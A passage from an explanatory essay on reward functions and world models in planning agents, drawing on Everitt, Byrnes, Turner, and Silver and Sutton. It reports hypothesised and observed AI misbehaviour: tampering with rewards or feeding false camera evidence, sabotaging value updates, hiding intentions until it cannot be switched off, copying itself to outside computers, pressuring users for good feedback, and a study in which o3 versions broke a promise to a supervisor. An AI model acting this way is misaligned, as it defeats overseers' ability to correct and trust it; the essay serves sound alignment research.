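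They also describe a variant that plans as if its current function would control all its future actions, even if someone changes the function. This agent has no reason to avoid the user. In the grid world, it accepts the correction and then gathers diamonds. But it also has no reason to protect its function from accidents. *The Veto Variable* (2026), which summarises this line of work, likewise lists indifference as a risk for agents that ignore the effects of modifying themselves.

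The proofs also assume that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's own actions. If other people or programs could read the function, an agent might gain by changing it, for example to convince them that it will cooperate. The results also concern incentives, which a practical agent may not follow exactly. *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners* (Everitt and Hutter, 2018), an earlier report on the same problem, warns against reading too much into results about ideal reasoners when the agent is a neural network.

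### A fixed function can still receive false evidence

In another version of the grid world, the agent can add fake diamonds to its camera image. A function that counts diamonds in that image would then give a high reward for an empty goal area, even though its code hadn't been changed.

V-JEPA 2-AC has this weakness in principle. A photograph of the finished task, held in front of the camera, would bring the latent state close to the goal. The robot arm is very unlikely to find this trick because it plans one short movement at a time, but a planner that could look further ahead and had a way to produce the photograph might find it.

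Everitt and colleagues discuss a remedy in which the reward function scores the agent's beliefs about the world instead of its latest observation. If the agent can remove the fake diamonds later, it needs to remember where the real ones are to predict what it will see once the fakes are gone. The agent therefore has a reason to keep its beliefs accurate even while the camera image is false.

This remedy is attractive for model-based agents because it depends on a world model. However, the reward function must be able to read the belief state, which is again difficult because the latent states are unlabelled. Further training could also reverse what a number in the state means, as in the battery example.

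An agent that foresaw such a change might have a reason to stop its world model from learning, since the updated model would make its future self pursue something else. This is an awkward result for a design with an immutable objective and a world model that keeps improving. Engineers could freeze the world model, update the reward function along with it, or build the agent to ignore future changes to the model. Everitt and colleagues show that ignoring future changes removes the incentive to stop the model from learning, provided that the model too affects the world only through the agent's actions.

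Isolating or encrypting the reward process would be simpler, but they don't expect such defences to hold against ever more capable agents. Preventing tampering also doesn't make the reward function a good one. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) proves that an agent will leave its goals alone if it foresees the effects of changing them and judges those effects by its current goals, but it too notes that this doesn't make the goals good.

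### Learned values steer most planners

In the tampering example, the problem comes from an agent that plans for its future reward signal. Byrnes doubts that ordinary model-based agents work like that. In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, he divides such an agent into a planner, which compares plans using learned rewards and values, and an updating process, which adjusts those learned scores afterward whenever the real reward differs from the prediction. The reward signal plays no part while the agent is considering a plan.

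That describes MuZero, which Byrnes uses as an example, and most of the systems counted earlier, since nine of the 13 rely entirely on learned scores. These agents would favor a plan to tamper with the reward only if its learned score were high.

Byrnes gives a human example in a later essay, *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025). Many people refuse to try a highly addictive drug because addiction conflicts with values they have already learned, even though their brain's reward system would respond strongly to the drug. Some alcoholics go further and take disulfiram, which makes drinking unpleasant, so in effect they edit their reward function to agree with their values.

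Whether an agent comes to value the reward signal itself depends on how learning assigns credit. Suppose a child learns that eating sweets predicts a reward. Years later, the child learns that a brain signal predicts the same reward. Since the sweets already predict the reward correctly, no prediction error remains, and the brain signal gains no value of its own.

This protection is weaker if the reward has no other good predictor. In *Reward button alignment*, Byrnes considers an agent whose reward comes from a physical button on a wall, and expects it would generally want someone to press the button. He was less sure in an earlier essay, where he said only that a robot with a reward button might or might not try to seize it. Putting the source of reward outside the agent, in plain view, could therefore give the agent an obvious thing to pursue.

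An agent whose goals don't include its reward signal isn't necessarily safer. If it can plan ahead and understands how its values change, it has a reason to prevent changes that conflict with its current values, just as a parent would refuse a treatment that made them stop loving their children. Byrnes expects such an agent, by default, to sabotage the process that updates its values. Its motive would differ from that of the grid-world agent, but it would also interfere with its reward.

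### Does reward become the goal?

Alex Turner makes a related argument, mainly about agents that learn a policy directly and don't plan. In his view, reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, and there is no general reason for the agent to adopt reward as its goal. Suppose people press a button to reward a robot for putting rubbish in a bin. The robot learns to recognise rubbish and carry it. It may later discover what the button does, but its training has never strengthened the habit of choosing actions because they lead to a button press.

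Turner argues that selecting agents for high reward doesn't guarantee that they will pursue reward, since evolution selected humans for passing on their genes and humans mostly care about other things. Selecting for reward also selects for everything that reliably accompanied it in training, such as clean floors in the case of a cleaning robot.

The argument fits planners less well. If a chess program searches deeply enough and the rules score every finished game, it will find the winning moves even if its network has learned to overvalue captured pieces. On this view, AlphaZero's network is just a shortcut for a search aimed at the true result. Turner responds that, in practice, the learned evaluations mostly determine AlphaZero's moves, though he accepts that a system that mainly searched on the reward itself would be optimising reward.

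Much of this disagreement depends on what scores the imagined steps. PETS optimises its written reward function, within the limits of its world model and its search. AlphaZero is a mixed case, because exact results enter its search only when a simulation reaches the end of a game. The objection is much weaker for MuZero, because searching longer brings its decisions closer to what its own networks predict without adding any true reward.

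Language models are a harder case for Turner's argument, because they have read about rewards and graders before reinforcement learning starts. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one reinforcement learning run that had no safety training. They trained copies of each version on one of two sets of invented documents. In one set, the automated grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and in the other the preferences are reversed. The copies then did a coding task in which they had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool. The late version broke its promise 87% of the time if the documents said the grader rewards finishing the task, and 9% if they said it rewards honesty. For the early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. Across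 14 coding tests, later versions also sided more with the grader on harmless matters of style, although the trend was weaker or unclear in some of the tests. The o3 model isn't a planner with a separate world model, so these results are weak evidence about how a system like MuZero would behave. But o3 learned to act on its beliefs about what the grader rewards even though the grader was outside the network, so a network can come to pursue a reward that is computed externally.

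### Silver and Sutton propose a reward that keeps learning

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) propose a very different arrangement from LeCun's immutable cost. They expect future agents to learn mainly from long streams of their own experience. They want rewards to come from measurable effects on the world, such as exam results or carbon dioxide levels. If people instead judge an agent's ideas in advance, the agent can't discover strategies that those people fail to appreciate.

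To let users direct such an agent, they suggest making the reward function a neural network that takes in the agent's interactions with the user and the world and outputs a single number. If a user asks to get fitter, the network might combine heart rate, hours of sleep and steps walked. The user's satisfaction would then be used to fine-tune the network to combine these measurements better. The agent would also have a world model that keeps learning and predicts the effects of its actions, including the reward.

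Under this proposal, the raw measurements are external, but a learned network determines which of them count, and a learned prediction scores the imagined steps. Both change by design, because Silver and Sutton see an adjustable reward as a way to notice and correct misalignment. They call it one possible approach and leave most of the details open. Silver has since left DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, according to Kahn (2026), in *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves*.

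The essay in which Byrnes discusses addictive drugs is a reply to this proposal. Byrnes agrees that powerful AI may well come from agents like these, but thinks the plan for controlling them would fail for two reasons.

An agent can raise the measurements that determine its reward without doing what the user meant. If a wearable tracker counts the user's steps, the agent could attach it to a paint shaker. If the reward depends on a Spanish exam, the agent could bribe the examiner. A sufficiently powerful agent could force the user to exercise.

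User feedback is supposed to catch such behaviour. Silver argued on a podcast that an agent whose overall goal was human well-being would change course once its actions began to distress people. Byrnes replies that the agent could also improve its score by controlling the signals of distress, for instance by pressuring people to give good feedback. He adds that adjusting the weights on 100 measurements doesn't help if every possible combination rewards something dangerous. He gives examples and a challenge to write down a reward function that avoids this problem, but he doesn't prove that every combination has it.

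Milder versions of the problem have already appeared in real systems. TD3 produced high-scoring but unnatural movements, and the YouTube agent's savings were much smaller on a quality measure it hadn't trained on. Neither agent tried to influence the people who wrote its reward, and neither had any means of doing so. The record supports the claim that optimising a measurement makes it diverge from what people wanted, but it provides no direct evidence about coercion.

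The second reason is that learned values can be wrong about new plans, and the agent can correct them only after it has acted. This is tolerable on Atari, where MuZero loses some points and learns from the mistake. Correction would come too late if the plan were to edit the reward function or copy the agent to a computer that its developers don't control.

### Why success so far is weak evidence

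Engineers usually deal with a bad reward by watching the agent, switching it off, changing something and retraining it. Mandhane and colleagues did this with their weighted reward for video compression. Byrnes expects this method to keep producing impressive and profitable agents for a while. It would stop working once an agent could plan well enough to treat the engineers' intervention as an obstacle and hide its intentions until they could no longer switch it off.

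If this is right, a long list of well-behaved agents is weak evidence about how the next one will behave. Researchers have usually repaired a published system several times, so the list leaves out many of the reward functions that went wrong, and the repairs worked on agents that couldn't resist them.

One reader of the essay suggested that developers might have to solve this problem anyway, because an agent that constantly games its reward wouldn't be very capable. That is plausible for cheating that people can see. Byrnes thinks developers can train flagrant lying out of today's models with ordinary feedback, but he worries about agents that have learned to avoid detection.

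Robot planners such as TD-MPC2 and V-JEPA 2-AC also look only a short way ahead, which leaves little room for plans such as gaining resources now to use later. Byrnes accepts that an objective limited to the next hour might reduce the motive to seize power, but points out that it would also sacrifice the long-term planning that Silver and Sutton want. Short horizons may be the safest feature of present planners, but developers have strong reasons to lengthen them.

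### Whether scale makes separation harder

Atari games supply an exact score at every step, and chess an exact result. Silver and Sutton write that earlier agents never moved from simulated problems with precisely defined rewards to open-ended problems whose rewards seem ill-defined. Nobody can write a rule that identifies a useful scientific idea the way a rule identifies checkmate. Larger agents would probably rely on learned judges, as robots trained in imagination already do.

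True rewards would also correct those judges less often. Byrnes expects an advanced agent to need many reward signals per second, but expects true ones, such as human feedback, to be rare and expensive. DreamerV2 learned from about 9,400 imagined states for every real input from the game, and each real input came with a true reward. If a larger agent practised at the same rate but got a true reward for only one real input in 1,000, it would learn from more than nine million imagined states per true reward. A mistake in the judge could shape a lot of behaviour before anyone could find it.

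Much of the mixing of reward and world model in today's agents is a design choice. DreamerV2 did about as well in a typical game without reward gradients, DiWA and V-JEPA 2-AC use frozen models, and Dreamer 4 has one-way attention. Scale helps keep the two separate, because very large models usually learn from general data before anyone has chosen a task, as V-JEPA 2's encoder did.

Freezing the model wouldn't suit Silver and Sutton, though, who want it to keep learning throughout the agent's life. Developers who share that aim would have to rely on stop-gradients and separate weights instead.

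These methods keep reward errors out of the world model, but they don't make the reward itself correct or readable. *Dream to Remember* still uses an unreadable classifier to determine what counts as success.

Byrnes describes a compromise that would make an agent's objective partly readable. Separate networks would each learn to predict one understandable consequence of a plan, such as how much food it will lead to, and a short written formula would combine the predictions into a score. People could read the formula and change it at any moment, and the agent's plans would change at once. Byrnes thinks the human brain works roughly like this, and that this explains why the same meal is attractive before dinner and unattractive afterwards.

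Some existing agents already make suitable predictions, such as the YouTube agent's estimates of quality and bitrate. Engineers could check each of these against a real measurement, which is easier than checking a single score for how good a plan is. Planning would still favor plans that the networks score too highly, and there is no instrument for measuring many important consequences, such as whether a person has been misled. Byrnes calls the idea a promising direction but admits having no particularly good plan for which consequences to predict or how to train the networks.
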